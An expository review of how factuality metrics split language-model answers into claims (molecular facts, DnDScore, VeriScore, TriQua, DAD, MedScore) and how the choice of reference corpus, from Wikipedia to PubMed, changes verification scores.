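Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, set two requirements for a claim that has to stand alone. It must mean the same by itself as it did in the answer, and it must add as little information as possible to achieve this. They call a claim that meets both a *molecular fact*. They make the second requirement precise by preferring, among all the rewrites that meet the first, the one that the most documents would support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version that adds her date of birth and her club,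 since many articles about her would not mention those.

Their procedure makes two calls to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model identifies the claim's main subject and decides from memory whether several people or things share that name. If they do, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession or a birth year. In the second call, it takes that detail from the answer and adds it to the claim. Several people are named Charles Osgood, so a claim about one of them needs the added detail, unlike a claim about Julius Robert Oppenheimer.

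Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's article.

| Claims given to the verifier | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims, unchanged | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
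| Rewritten with the prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checker | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every method of adding context helped. The molecular method was best at catching unsupported claims, although it still missed most of them, and the simple prompt was slightly better overall. The argument for the molecular method is that it adds less unnecessary material. In a small sample of 25 claims from each method, people judged 52% of the molecular facts to be both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple prompt.

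A second experiment tested the two older rewriting prompts on 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers to measure the harm from adding too much. When a rewritten claim included a neighbouring fact, GPT-4 wrote an article that supported everything in the answer except that fact. In one case, the rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" called the album a compilation, which the article didn't mention. The verifier then rejected the rewritten claim, although the article supported the original. After checking such cases by hand, Gunjal and Durrett concluded that the simple prompt had added too much to 9.6% of claims and SAFE's prompt to 1.7%. Because a biography contains dozens of claims, even low rates can lead to several errors being attributed to the wrong claims in one answer.

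Rewriting a claim can also change what the verifier checks. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives an invented example in which an answer describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. A fine split produces the claim "He was a director", which is true. Rewriting turns this into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false because it restores the wrong decade that the split had left out.

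*DnDScore* avoids this by keeping both versions. In a single call, the splitter writes a list of small claims and a matching list of the same claims with context added. The verifier receives each pair with the evidence and is instructed to judge only the small claim, using the longer one to understand it. For a sentence about Liam Neeson, one pair was "He gained recognition" and "Liam Neeson gained recognition". The same list included a claim that the mid-1990s are the years around 1995. The sentence never stated this, and the claim would pass whatever the sentence had said about Neeson.

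The DnDScore paper tried nine combinations of splitting, rewriting and checking on the 12 models' biographies. Small claims checked on their own gave an average score of 33.0%. Adding context to each claim with the molecular method gave 46.0%, and the full DnDScore method gave 51.6%. The highest score, 61.5%, came from adding context to the sentence first, splitting it, and showing the verifier the full sentence beside each claim. The handling of context therefore changed the score by up to 28.5 points, far more than the choice among reasonable splitters did in the earlier comparison. The higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, because Min and colleagues never had people check these biographies. Adding context before splitting also tends to repeat the same easy fact in several claims, which can inflate the score.

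### Extracting only what can be checked

FActScore's prompt turns every sentence into claims, which suits biographies because nearly every sentence states a fact. Other answers contain opinions, advice and remarks to the reader. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer published in 2024, extracts only claims that someone could verify. Its splitter receives each sentence along with the three before it and the one after it, and keeps details such as time and place in the claim. A sentence with nothing to verify yields no claims, so it does not affect the score.

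VeriScore's claims are therefore fewer and larger. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* tested VeriScore's and FActScore's prompts on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. VeriScore's prompt produced an average of 8.3 claims per input, and FActScore's 22.9. The study then measured how well the verdicts on the claims predicted human labels for the whole sentence or answer, using *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts. VeriScore's prompt scored 69.8 and FActScore's 65.5.

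Claimify, a 2025 method by Metropolitansky and Larson, first selects the content worth checking, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally writes the claims. Its designers also proposed judging a splitter separately on whether the text supports each claim, whether each claim makes sense alone, and whether the list covers everything that can be checked. DecompScore combines support and coverage into a single count and does not measure whether claims make sense alone. Staged pipelines like Claimify cost more and run more slowly, according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*.

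### Giving claims a structure

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context attached to a claim but counts it separately. Its splitter writes simple facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "France, is located in, Europe". If a fact holds only under some condition, the splitter adds the condition as a *qualifier*. The statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, becomes one triple about the population with two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion.

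The verifier reads the triple and its qualifiers together and marks any part that is wrong. The score is the number of supported parts divided by the total number, after merging duplicates. If only the year is wrong, the population statement gets 2/3. VeriScore would treat it as one claim and give it zero.

On 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 points, depending on which of five language models ran the system. VeriScore's average error was 8.7 to 9.0 points. TriQua had the lowest error with all five models, but its lead over VeriScore was always under one point. When Liu and colleagues scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, the error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points, so most of the benefit seems to come from partial credit. The comparison is also biased towards partial credit, because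 the human scores are based on FActScore's small claims.

### Training a splitter

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trains a small splitter to suit a particular verifier. The splitter, called DAD, works through four steps in one call:

1. It finds the part of the sentence that can be checked.
2. It rewrites that part to stand alone, or reports that this is impossible.
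3. It lists relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time or negation.
4. It writes the claims.

Llama 3.1 8B first learned to imitate about 13,700 examples written by a model fifty times its size. It then practised on sentences with known labels and received a reward for each attempt. One part of the reward was for correct formatting, and another came from a language model that compared the claims with a quality checklist. The third part depended on the verifier:

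reward = 1 − (p − l)²

Here l is 1 if the sentence is supported and 0 if it is not, and p is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that each claim is supported. Suppose a sentence is unsupported and the verifier, scoring it whole, gives it a probability of 0.7. The reward is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. If the splitter separates the sentence into a true claim and a false one, and the verifier gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the reward rises to 0.91.

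DAD reached a macro-F1 of 71.8 across six test settings, 2.6 points above the same model with the same prompt but no training. The untrained 405-billion-parameter model scored 71.1. The gains were uneven, and VeriScore's prompt did slightly better on one set of general-knowledge answers.

When the researchers left out the imitation stage and the checklist, the splitter learned to produce fewer claims. The number fell from 2.0 to 1.5 on single sentences, and macro-F1 on the general-knowledge answers fell from 68.6 to 64.9. A verifier's success on its training data is therefore a poor guide to how finely a splitter should divide other texts.

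### Whether splitting helps at all

Splitting can make verdicts less accurate when the statement is short and the evidence is already at hand. Liu and colleagues tested this on ClearFacts, a set of difficult claims supplied with evidence. Their largest model scored an F1 of 86.2 when it read each claim whole, 85.9 with TriQua, 83.6 with VeriScore and 81.1 with RefChecker, which uses plain triples. With a smaller model, the gap between whole claims and TriQua grew to about four points. Hu, Long and Wang had reported in 2025 that splitting can make a strong verifier less accurate on short claims, because extraction errors carry over into the verdict.

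Splitting a sentence into more claims also makes a true sentence more likely to be rejected, because these tests reject the whole statement if any part of it fails. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent. A true sentence split into three claims passes with probability 0.95³, or 86%, but one split into eleven passes with probability 0.95¹¹, or 57%. This may explain part of FActScore's weak result in the comparison with VeriScore above. On single sentences by ChatGPT, FActScore's prompt produced 11 claims per sentence and a macro-F1 of 73.7, while VeriScore's produced fewer than 3 claims and a macro-F1 of 82.8. FActScore itself averages over claims, so one wrong rejection among eleven lowers that sentence's credit by only an eleventh.

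Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, question whether every sentence in a long answer needs splitting. Their system discards sentences with nothing to check and maps the connections between people, places and things in each remaining sentence. If the map is in one piece and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks each connection separately, with the full sentence as context. The system rewrites any connections the verifier cannot settle as fuller claims and runs another search for those.

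Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck and VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both systems covered and found almost equal balanced accuracy, at 73.8% and 74.4% respectively. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences.) ElementCheck scored higher, 57.1% against 51.8%, when the verifier also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence. Over the full dataset, ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 34 claims. The additional checks apparently did little to improve accuracy, although a test with one label per sentence doesn't measure whether a method shows which half of the sentence is wrong.

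The best evidence for splitting comes from long answers. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a system called DyDecomp produced fewer than two claims per answer on long replies from Microsoft's Copilot. It recognised 94% of the supported replies but only 8% of the unsupported ones. DAD, which produced about 31 claims per reply, recognised 61% of the supported replies and 50% of the unsupported ones, which is more balanced but still not much better than guessing.

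Smaller units also make verdicts more consistent, because graders are more likely to disagree about a sentence that is half right. Bouchard and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o grade the same samples, and the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

### Why reports on claim quality differ

Bouchard and colleagues report the most favourable check of a splitter. Two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. They found that 409 were faithful to the answers and that only three facts were missing. Thirteen claims, nearly one per answer, did not make sense on their own.

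Other tests of claim extraction gave worse results. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether the source text supported each extracted claim. On biographies, about 99% of claims from each of the three systems they compared were supported. On LongFact, a set of answers about subjects such as psychology, business and virology, the rate was about 98% for TriQua, 96% to 97% for VeriScore, and 91% to 93% for RefChecker. Human annotators in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that FActScore's claims covered the text well but overlapped almost everywhere, and some were trivial, such as a claim that 12 February 2025 is a date. Huang and colleagues identified several types of problems in claims extracted from medical answers.

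Much of the difference comes from the kind of text. Bouchard and colleagues' 15 answers were biographies or lists of facts about a chemical element, a scientific law, a nerve or a mountain. Each answer has one named subject, and most of its statements hold without conditions. LongFact's answers deal with abstract ideas that are hard to express as short statements, especially as plain triples.

The studies also measure different things, since a claim can be faithful to the text and still be trivial, repeat another claim, or lack the context needed to check it. They use different splitters too, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much stronger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama that ran FActScore's prompt in the comparison with DAD. A rate of 409 in 410 is therefore believable for a capable model on encyclopedic text, but it is weak evidence about replies to patients, where a dose, an exception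 or a warning may be spread over several sentences.

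## MedScore: splitting medical answers into claims

Replies to patients are written very differently from biographies. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sprained ankle: "I'm sorry your sprained ankle has given you such a painful week. Put ice on it for 15 minutes at a time. You can walk on it if it takes your weight. It usually heals within six weeks. If it is broken, you will need a cast or a boot. Numb toes are a reason to go to hospital."

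The first sentence expresses sympathy, which no textbook could confirm. The second is an instruction, which is neither true nor false as written. The third and fifth hold only under a condition, and the fourth makes sense only to a reader who knows what "it" is. Only the last reads like a sentence from a reference work. FActScore's prompt, which uses biography examples, tends to turn all six into claims, and any claim that no source could support then counts as an error.

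Huang and colleagues designed MedScore for this kind of text. They listed the ways splitting medical answers into claims goes wrong, then wrote a prompt to prevent those errors.

### Seven faults

The names of the faults in this table come from Huang and colleagues, and the examples use the ankle reply.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | "The patient has had a painful week." | It concerns this patient's experience, which no medical source covers. |
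| Hallucinated | "The ankle is broken." | The reply only said what would follow if it were. |
| Incomplete | "People can walk on a sprained ankle." | The condition about bearing weight is missing. |
| Wrongly structured | "Put ice on it for 15 minutes at a time." | An order is hard to compare with statements in a reference work. |
| Context-dependent | "It usually heals within six weeks." | "It" could be anything. |
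| Redundant | "A sprained ankle usually heals", listed beside "A sprained ankle usually heals within six weeks" | The same information counts twice. |
| Omitted | No claim about numb toes | The splitter missed a statement worth checking. |

"Hallucinated" and "omitted" here describe the splitter's mistakes, not the chatbot's. "Hallucinated" covers plausible inferences as well as inventions. MedScore does not measure whether the chatbot's answer left out something the patient needed.

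Incomplete claims are probably the most dangerous of the seven in medicine. They can read well but make an assertion that isn't in the answer, whereas context-dependent claims are often visibly faulty. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers tended to accept overly general claims because many passages in the medical literature seem relevant to them.

MedScore and VeriScore define "unverifiable" differently. VeriScore requires a verifiable claim to describe an event or state with all its necessary details, which much medical advice does not do. MedScore instead excludes statements specific to the encounter with one patient, including expressions of sympathy, reports of conversations and descriptions of the patient's symptoms. This is sensible when claims are checked against medical literature, but a chatbot could get a patient's history wrong without losing points.

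### The prompt

MedScore uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split replies into claims one sentence at a time. Each request contains a set of rules, ten worked examples, the sentence and the surrounding reply. Splitting all of AskDocsAI and PUMA, the two medical datasets in the study, cost $18.

Under the rules, the model must leave out personal experiences and accounts of past events, and keep any condition in the sentence. It must replace phrases such as "your partner" or "this" with a general description drawn from the context. It must also remove openings such as "I recommend" and turn an order into a statement that doing the thing is helpful. If nothing remains, the model writes "No verifiable claim". Following these rules, the model would remove the first sentence of the ankle reply and produce claims such as "Putting ice on a sprained ankle for 15 minutes at a time is helpful"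 and "People with a sprained ankle can walk on it if it takes their weight".

Turning instructions into statements makes them checkable, but it can change what the verifier checks. "Take ibuprofen for your headache" becomes "Ibuprofen is helpful for headaches", which is true even if the person asking is seven months pregnant and should avoid it. The splitter can add the pregnancy as a condition only if its input mentions it. In all ten worked examples, the context contains only the reply, not the patient's question, although the researchers supplied the question when they ran MedScore on PUMA.

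One PUMA answer shows how this can go wrong. Someone with a fever of 102°F asked for a home remedy, and another user suggested bathing in lukewarm water with rubbing alcohol in it. This is dangerous because the body can absorb the alcohol through the skin and lungs. MedScore produced the claim "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water", which is true but leaves out the bathing and the fever. Huang and colleagues present the claim as valid, but it looks incomplete by their own definition.

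The worked examples began as eight sentences, each from a different randomly chosen reply. GPT-4o split them using FActScore's prompt, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. After testing several versions, they dropped one example and added three. They describe the final set as half positive and half negative, but in the printed prompt six examples yield claims and four yield none.

MedScore compares different prompts to show what each part contributes. The last column gives the share of claims that GPT-4o accepted as true using only its internal knowledge.

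| Prompt | Claims per reply | Accepted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eight examples, no rules | 18.2 | 44.1% |
| Rules, no examples | 13.7 | 82.4% |
| Rules and eight examples | 13.2 | 71.9% |
| Rules and ten examples (final version) | 11.9 | 76.5% |

With examples but no rules, the claims were about as poor as FActScore's. The rules accounted for most of the improvement. Wanner and colleagues had found that examples mattered more than instructions for splitting biographies, but the two results are compatible because they compared short, general instructions, while MedScore's rules address specific faults.

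The prompt with rules and no examples got the highest factuality score, but the researchers rejected it after finding that many of its claims were plausible inferences that the sentence did not state. A higher score is therefore not evidence of a better split.

### The three datasets

Huang and colleagues built the **AskDocsAI** dataset from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer questions from the public. They collected posts from the end of 2015 to the end of 2022, removed short ones and any with links, and kept one doctor's reply per question. This left 343 pairs, of which they used 300. They then had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, rewrite each reply to make it clearer for the patient, and told it not to add diagnoses or treatments. The average reply grew from about five sentences to seven, and the sentences became longer.

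A massage therapist asked how long she would need to recover after surgery to remove cysts from her wrists. The doctor wrote that "most surgeons I know" recommend waiting four to eight weeks before returning to physically demanding work. Llama rewrote this as a statement that, based on the doctor's knowledge, most surgeons recommend this wait. MedScore then reduced it to the claim that most surgeons recommend it. The two rewrites had turned a remark about surgeons the doctor knew into a claim about surgeons in general. The verifier rejected the claim because the passages it was given contained no such general recommendation.

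The rewriting also gave the replies an unusual style. Llama had to write on the doctor's behalf, with "I spoke to your doctor" as a sample opening. Many sentences therefore report what the doctor said, wanted or emphasised, which a chatbot answering a patient directly would rarely do. These sentences tend to produce claims that are invalid under the taxonomy because they are unverifiable or wrongly structured, so AskDocsAI probably makes FActScore's prompt look worse than it would on ordinary chatbot answers.

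**PUMA** contains 10,067 answers to 3,195 health questions on Yahoo Answers. Doctors did not write the answers, which are short, informal and often poor. Passages in them were already labeled as causes, suggestions, experiences, questions or information.

To test MedScore outside medicine, the researchers used 96 English questions about culture from CaLMQA, which came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They removed the word "medical" from the first sentence of the prompt but kept the medical examples.

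Huang and colleagues released MedScore as a preprint in 2025 and published the final version at ACL in July 2026. The title's description of the answers changed from "free-form" to "open-ended long-form". The preprint illustrated the taxonomy with sentences from both medical datasets, but the main examples in the ACL version all come from PUMA.

### How many claims each method extracts

The researchers compared MedScore with FActScore's prompt and with VeriScore. They also passed MedScore's claims through Core, a 2025 filter that removes repeated claims and those unfaithful to the source sentence.

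| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore | MedScore with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskDocsAI: claims per reply | 28.6 | 11.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| AskDocsAI: replies with no claims | 0% | 0% | 14.7% | 0.3% |
| PUMA: claims per answer | 13.3 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| PUMA: answers with no claims | 0% | 9.3% | 53.7% | 27.6% |
| CaLMQA: claims per answer | 22.6 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| CaLMQA: answers with no claims | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

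FActScore's prompt produced more than four claims per sentence on AskDocsAI, while VeriScore produced about one for every two sentences. One PUMA answer about losing weight quickly mentions starvation and laxatives but recommends neither. FActScore's prompt produced nine claims from it, including "There is a recommendation being discussed", and the researchers judged only one of the nine valid. VeriScore produced no claims, and MedScore produced three. One of MedScore's claims, "Using laxatives is mentioned as a method for weight loss", leaves out the writer's advice against using them.

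When a splitter extracts no claims from a reply, Huang and colleagues treat this as a sign of omission, because they assume that every doctor's reply contains some medical information. This is usually reasonable. But in one of the prompt's own examples, the doctor mostly asks which tests the patient wants and suggests a specialist if the tests are unusual, so a splitter could fairly find nothing to check. The measure is also crude, since a splitter that extracted only one claim from every reply would get a perfect score.

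### How many of the claims are valid

Two annotators checked all the claims from ten randomly chosen AskDocsAI replies for the first six faults. The table gives rounded averages of their counts. A claim can have more than one fault.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore | MedScore with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 212 | 86 | 24 | 60 |
| **Valid** | **36 (17%)** | **64 (74%)** | **22 (92%)** | **42 (70%)** |
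| Unverifiable | 79 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Hallucinated | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 30 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Wrongly structured | 26 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Context-dependent | 50 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Redundant | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VeriScore's claims were the cleanest, but MedScore produced almost three times as many valid ones. MedScore also produced nearly twice as many valid claims as FActScore's prompt, though its full list of claims was less than half as long. Finding errors in an answer requires valid claims about as much of it as possible, so on these figures MedScore is the best starting point.

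MedScore almost eliminated redundant and context-dependent claims. Incomplete claims, which lose a condition or other qualifying detail, fell only from 14% of FActScore's claims to 10% of MedScore's. They were MedScore's most common fault, even though preserving conditions was one of the main reasons for designing a medical splitter.

Core did not help. It removed 22 of MedScore's 64 valid claims but only 4 of its 22 invalid ones.

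Huang and colleagues also tried DnDScore, which pairs each small claim with a longer version that restores its context. They found most of the results invalid. For example, "Your doctor emphasized something" became "The doctor who is responsible for your treatment emphasized something", which identifies the doctor but is just as useless. The paper illustrates this with three sentences from one reply and gives no error rate, so it only suggests that adding context cannot fix a claim that was not worth extracting.

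### The test on PUMA

The researchers used PUMA's marked passages to check far more answers automatically. They counted causes, suggestions and information as verifiable, and excluded experiences and questions. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each claim followed from a verifiable passage. An answer's *verifiable rate* is the share of its claims that follow from such a passage.

A method can get a high rate by extracting only the easiest claims. The *adjusted verifiable rate* therefore scores an answer −1 if the answer has a verifiable passage but the method extracts no claims.

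| | Verifiable rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| MedScore | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| VeriScore | 82.2% | 47.5% |

MedScore comes first after the adjustment, but its lead over VeriScore depends on the size of the penalty. If the unadjusted rate averages only answers with claims, and z is the share of verifiable answers without any, then

adjusted rate = (1 − z) × verifiable rate − z

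VeriScore's two figures imply that z is about 19%. If answers with no extracted claims scored 0 instead of −1, VeriScore's adjusted rate would be 66.5% and MedScore's would be 64.6%, which reverses their order. The −1 penalty scores extracting nothing below extracting only worthless claims, and the researchers give no particular reason for that choice.

MedScore leads FActScore by under four points here, compared with 57 points in the manual check. The automatic test is much more lenient. It accepts a claim that follows from a verifiable passage even if the claim is redundant, incomplete or impossible to understand on its own. It also rejects some good claims because PUMA leaves some verifiable passages unmarked. The test is therefore a weak measure of validity as the taxonomy defines it.

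### How far the evidence goes

The central result, 17% against 74%, comes from ten replies. MedScore extracted 8.6 claims per reply from these, compared with 11.9 across the whole dataset, so they seem to have been shorter or simpler than average.

If each claim were an independent observation, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of valid claims would be about 13–23% for FActScore, 64–82% for MedScore and 74–98% for VeriScore. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same reply tend to have the same problems. Even so, MedScore's advantage over FActScore is too large to be due to chance. The sample is too small to say much about how MedScore and VeriScore differ in the share of valid claims, but the difference in the number of claims, measured across all 300 replies, is clear.

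The annotators' agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good for a task with so many overlapping categories. But both annotators had helped write the paper, and they judged the claims by the same faults listed in MedScore's prompt for the splitter to avoid. FActScore's prompt had no such guidance and did not include the rest of the reply. The experiment shows that a model can follow the rules fairly well. Showing that the rules pick out the claims that matter would require outside judges, preferably clinicians.

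Faults in the claims do not always affect the final score much. *VetScore* (2026), which applies a similar method to veterinary answers, reports a manual check of 120 text segments and their claims. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and correcting them changed those segments' scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. The effect is much larger with FActScore's prompt on AskDocsAI, where most claims are faulty. When GPT-4o judged the claims from memory, the same replies scored 32% with FActScore's claims and 77% with MedScore's.

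Huang and colleagues conclude that FActScore underestimates the accuracy of medical answers and VeriScore overestimates it. Neither conclusion is established, because no clinician labelled the claims true or false, so the true accuracy is unknown. The conclusion about FActScore is still plausible, because FActScore extracts many claims that no medical source could support.

The argument about VeriScore is weaker. The researchers attribute its higher scores to its smaller number of claims, but having fewer claims raises the score only if the missing ones would have failed more often than the rest. In addition, only one of the five sources of evidence they tried gave VeriScore a higher score than MedScore on AskDocsAI.

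Studies with known labels give some independent support for the view that FActScore's prompt splits too finely. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that its own splitter did better than a FActScore-style one on all five fact-checking datasets it tested, by margins from 0.013 to 0.219. The paper's explanation is that FActScore-style splitting weakens expressions of uncertainty and attributions to a source. However, those datasets start from claims written for checking and are much tidier than replies to patients.

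*MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026) contains 540 questions and chatbot answers on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, and clinicians judged the answers for accuracy and completeness. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, ran MedScore on these answers and obtained 27,751 claims. That is about 51 claims per answer and 2.7 per sentence, compared with 12 and 1.8 on AskDocsAI, so the number of claims varies greatly with the kind of answer.

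One answer described dizziness on standing, "also known as orthostatic hypotension", as common in pregnancy. A clinician objected that orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis, not another name for dizziness. MedScore had turned that phrase into a separate claim, which a verifier needs to find the error.

Even with good splits like this one, MedScore using its original verifier flagged only 24.6% of the sentences in which clinicians had marked a factual error. Some of those marks were doubtful, since a second group of clinicians upheld only 86 of 225. The system also missed errors because it failed to find evidence or judge it correctly, so Huang, Dai and colleagues' experiment cannot show how many it missed because of the splitter alone.

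## Choosing the reference corpus

A claim is supported only relative to a source, so the choice of source can change the score by 25 points, even when the text is properly split into claims.

### The same claims against five sources

Huang and colleagues checked the claims in their study against up to five sources. The first three were the built-in knowledge of GPT-4o, Mistral Small 3 (a smaller open model) and OpenBioLLM (an open model with extra medical training). Each model was given only the claim and labelled it true or false. The fourth source, used only for the AskDocsAI claims, was the doctor's original reply, which Llama had rewritten to produce the answer. The fifth, used for all the claims, was ten retrieved passages, taken from medical literature for the two medical datasets and from Wikipedia for CaLMQA. Mistral Small 3 compared the claims with these last two sources.

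| Answers | Splitter | GPT-4o's memory | OpenBioLLM's memory | Mistral's memory | Doctor's reply | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskDocsAI | FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 46.1% | 80.9% | 50.0% |
| AskDocsAI | MedScore | 76.5% | 95.6% | 78.1% | 94.7% | 70.1% |
| AskDocsAI | VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 77.2% | 94.4% | 68.2% |
| PUMA | FActScore | 35.4% | 80.9% | 40.6% | – | 47.3% |
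| PUMA | MedScore | 78.5% | 92.8% | 71.3% | – | 61.6% |
| PUMA | VeriScore | 78.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% | – | 59.5% |
| CaLMQA | FActScore | 39.8% | – | 43.7% | – | 60.4% |
| CaLMQA | MedScore | 70.8% | – | 62.6% | – | 69.0% |
| CaLMQA | VeriScore | 74.8% | – | 63.4% | – | 62.2% |

The averages leave out answers from which the splitter extracted no claims, and GPT-4o's figures for PUMA come from a random sample of 1,000 answers.

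OpenBioLLM's 95.6% for MedScore's AskDocsAI claims is the least informative figure in that row. The model also accepted 84.3% of FActScore's claims, most of which were too garbled or too personal for any medical source to confirm. The prompt told the models to answer "False" whenever they could not verify a claim, and GPT-4o rejected about two thirds of FActScore's claims under this rule.

The gap between the doctor's reply (94.7%) and the medical literature (70.1%) is more useful, because the claims and the verifier were the same in both tests. At least 24.6% of the claims in an average answer must therefore match what the doctor wrote but lack support in the retrieved passages. Unless the doctors were wrong very often, much of the gap must come from missing evidence. Huang and colleagues read the verifier's explanations and concluded that missing evidence was the main reason it rejected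 true claims. In a run with five passages per claim, over 70% of the rejections were due to a lack of direct evidence. Some of that evidence was probably in the corpus but was not retrieved, since the score kept rising as the verifier received more passages.

But the doctor-reply figure is inflated, because the answers are rewrites of the replies that the verifier checked them against. The replies also support claims that are otherwise unverifiable, such as "The doctor wants to see the patient again". Such claims made up about 9% of MedScore's claims in the manual check. If that share is typical, they could explain up to 9 of the 25 points. The verifier would also accept any mistake that an answer repeated from the doctor's reply.

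Huang and colleagues therefore use the 94.7% only to check how faithfully Llama rewrote the replies, and it is quite good evidence for that. When they split the doctors' own replies into claims and compared them with those same replies, Mistral Small 3 accepted 99.4% of the claims. So Mistral's mistakes explain little of the remaining 5%, most of which is probably material that Llama added.

### How the sources compare

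Most evaluators choose from six kinds of source, apart from special cases such as clinical notes, where the authority is the patient's own record.

| Source | Coverage | Authority | Currency | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Broad, but thin on specialist topics | Volunteer editors, who often cite reviews | Continuous edits | Some, often over numbers and dates |
| Open web | Widest | Anything from health agencies to blogs | Most current | Frequent |
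| PubMed abstracts | Millions of studies, in summary | Varies from study to study | New studies join old ones | Frequent |
| Textbooks and clinical reference articles | Standard medical knowledge | Expert authors | Depends on the edition | Less frequent |
| Knowledge graph | Simple relations between concepts | Curated vocabularies | Periodic releases | Possible between vocabularies |
| A model's memory | Unknown | None that a reader can check | Favours older knowledge | Hidden |

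### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's coverage is good enough for most biographies. In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues tested how often the metric rejects true claims because Wikipedia omits them. They searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people and found support for three. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir called *Cut*, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention.

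Three in 30 is 10%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. A 10% rate would have a noticeable but limited effect on the scores. ChatGPT scored 16% for the least prominent people. If a tenth of the other 84% of claims were true, its score would be about 24%, still far below the 80% it reached for the most prominent. This estimate may not apply to patients' questions about rare diseases, because nobody has run a similar check on them.

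Wikipedia also contradicts itself more often than the few cases in the FActScore study suggest. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from the English edition and had a language model search the rest of Wikipedia for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. At 3.3%, a source text with 30 facts would contain about one contradicted fact on average. The true rate is probably higher, since the search can miss contradictions.

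In a separate collection of contradictions that Semnani and colleagues assembled, more than half were about numbers, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. They also found that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset. In one case from that dataset, the article on the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier says that he received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title to 23 years earlier, around the time of his birth. A verifier will accept whichever date appears in the passage it is given.

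Huang and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their medical corpus because it was so broad that searches for evidence sometimes returned the plots of medical films and television series. A plot summary can describe a disease or treatment in much the same words as a clinical article, so a verifier given a short extract may fail to distinguish the two.

### Everyday claims and research claims

Wikipedia can still be the better source for common health questions. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, ran one fact-checking program on four sets of claims and changed only where it looked for evidence. The sources were 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed (the main database of medical research papers), English Wikipedia, and the short extracts Google displays with its search results.

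The table gives F1 scores for supported claims. The second column shows the scores with evidence supplied by each dataset's creators. The last column is not in the study. It shows the score a program would get by accepting every claim, calculated from the share of supported claims in each dataset.

| Claims | Supplied evidence | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
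| SciFact (research findings) | 82.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| PubMedQA (research findings) | 77.3 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| HealthFC (consumer health) | 81.9 | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| CoVert (health claims on Twitter) | 83.4 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 85.7 |

PubMed did slightly better than Wikipedia on research findings but worse on everyday claims. Google's high scores on the research claims are misleading, because those claims came from sentences in PubMed abstracts, which Google could find. The last column shows that accepting every claim would have matched or beaten most of these results, which is a reason for caution about all of them. Wikipedia's advantage on everyday claims is probably real, because it beat PubMed on both precision and recall, but the test provides little evidence of how well either source exposes false claims.

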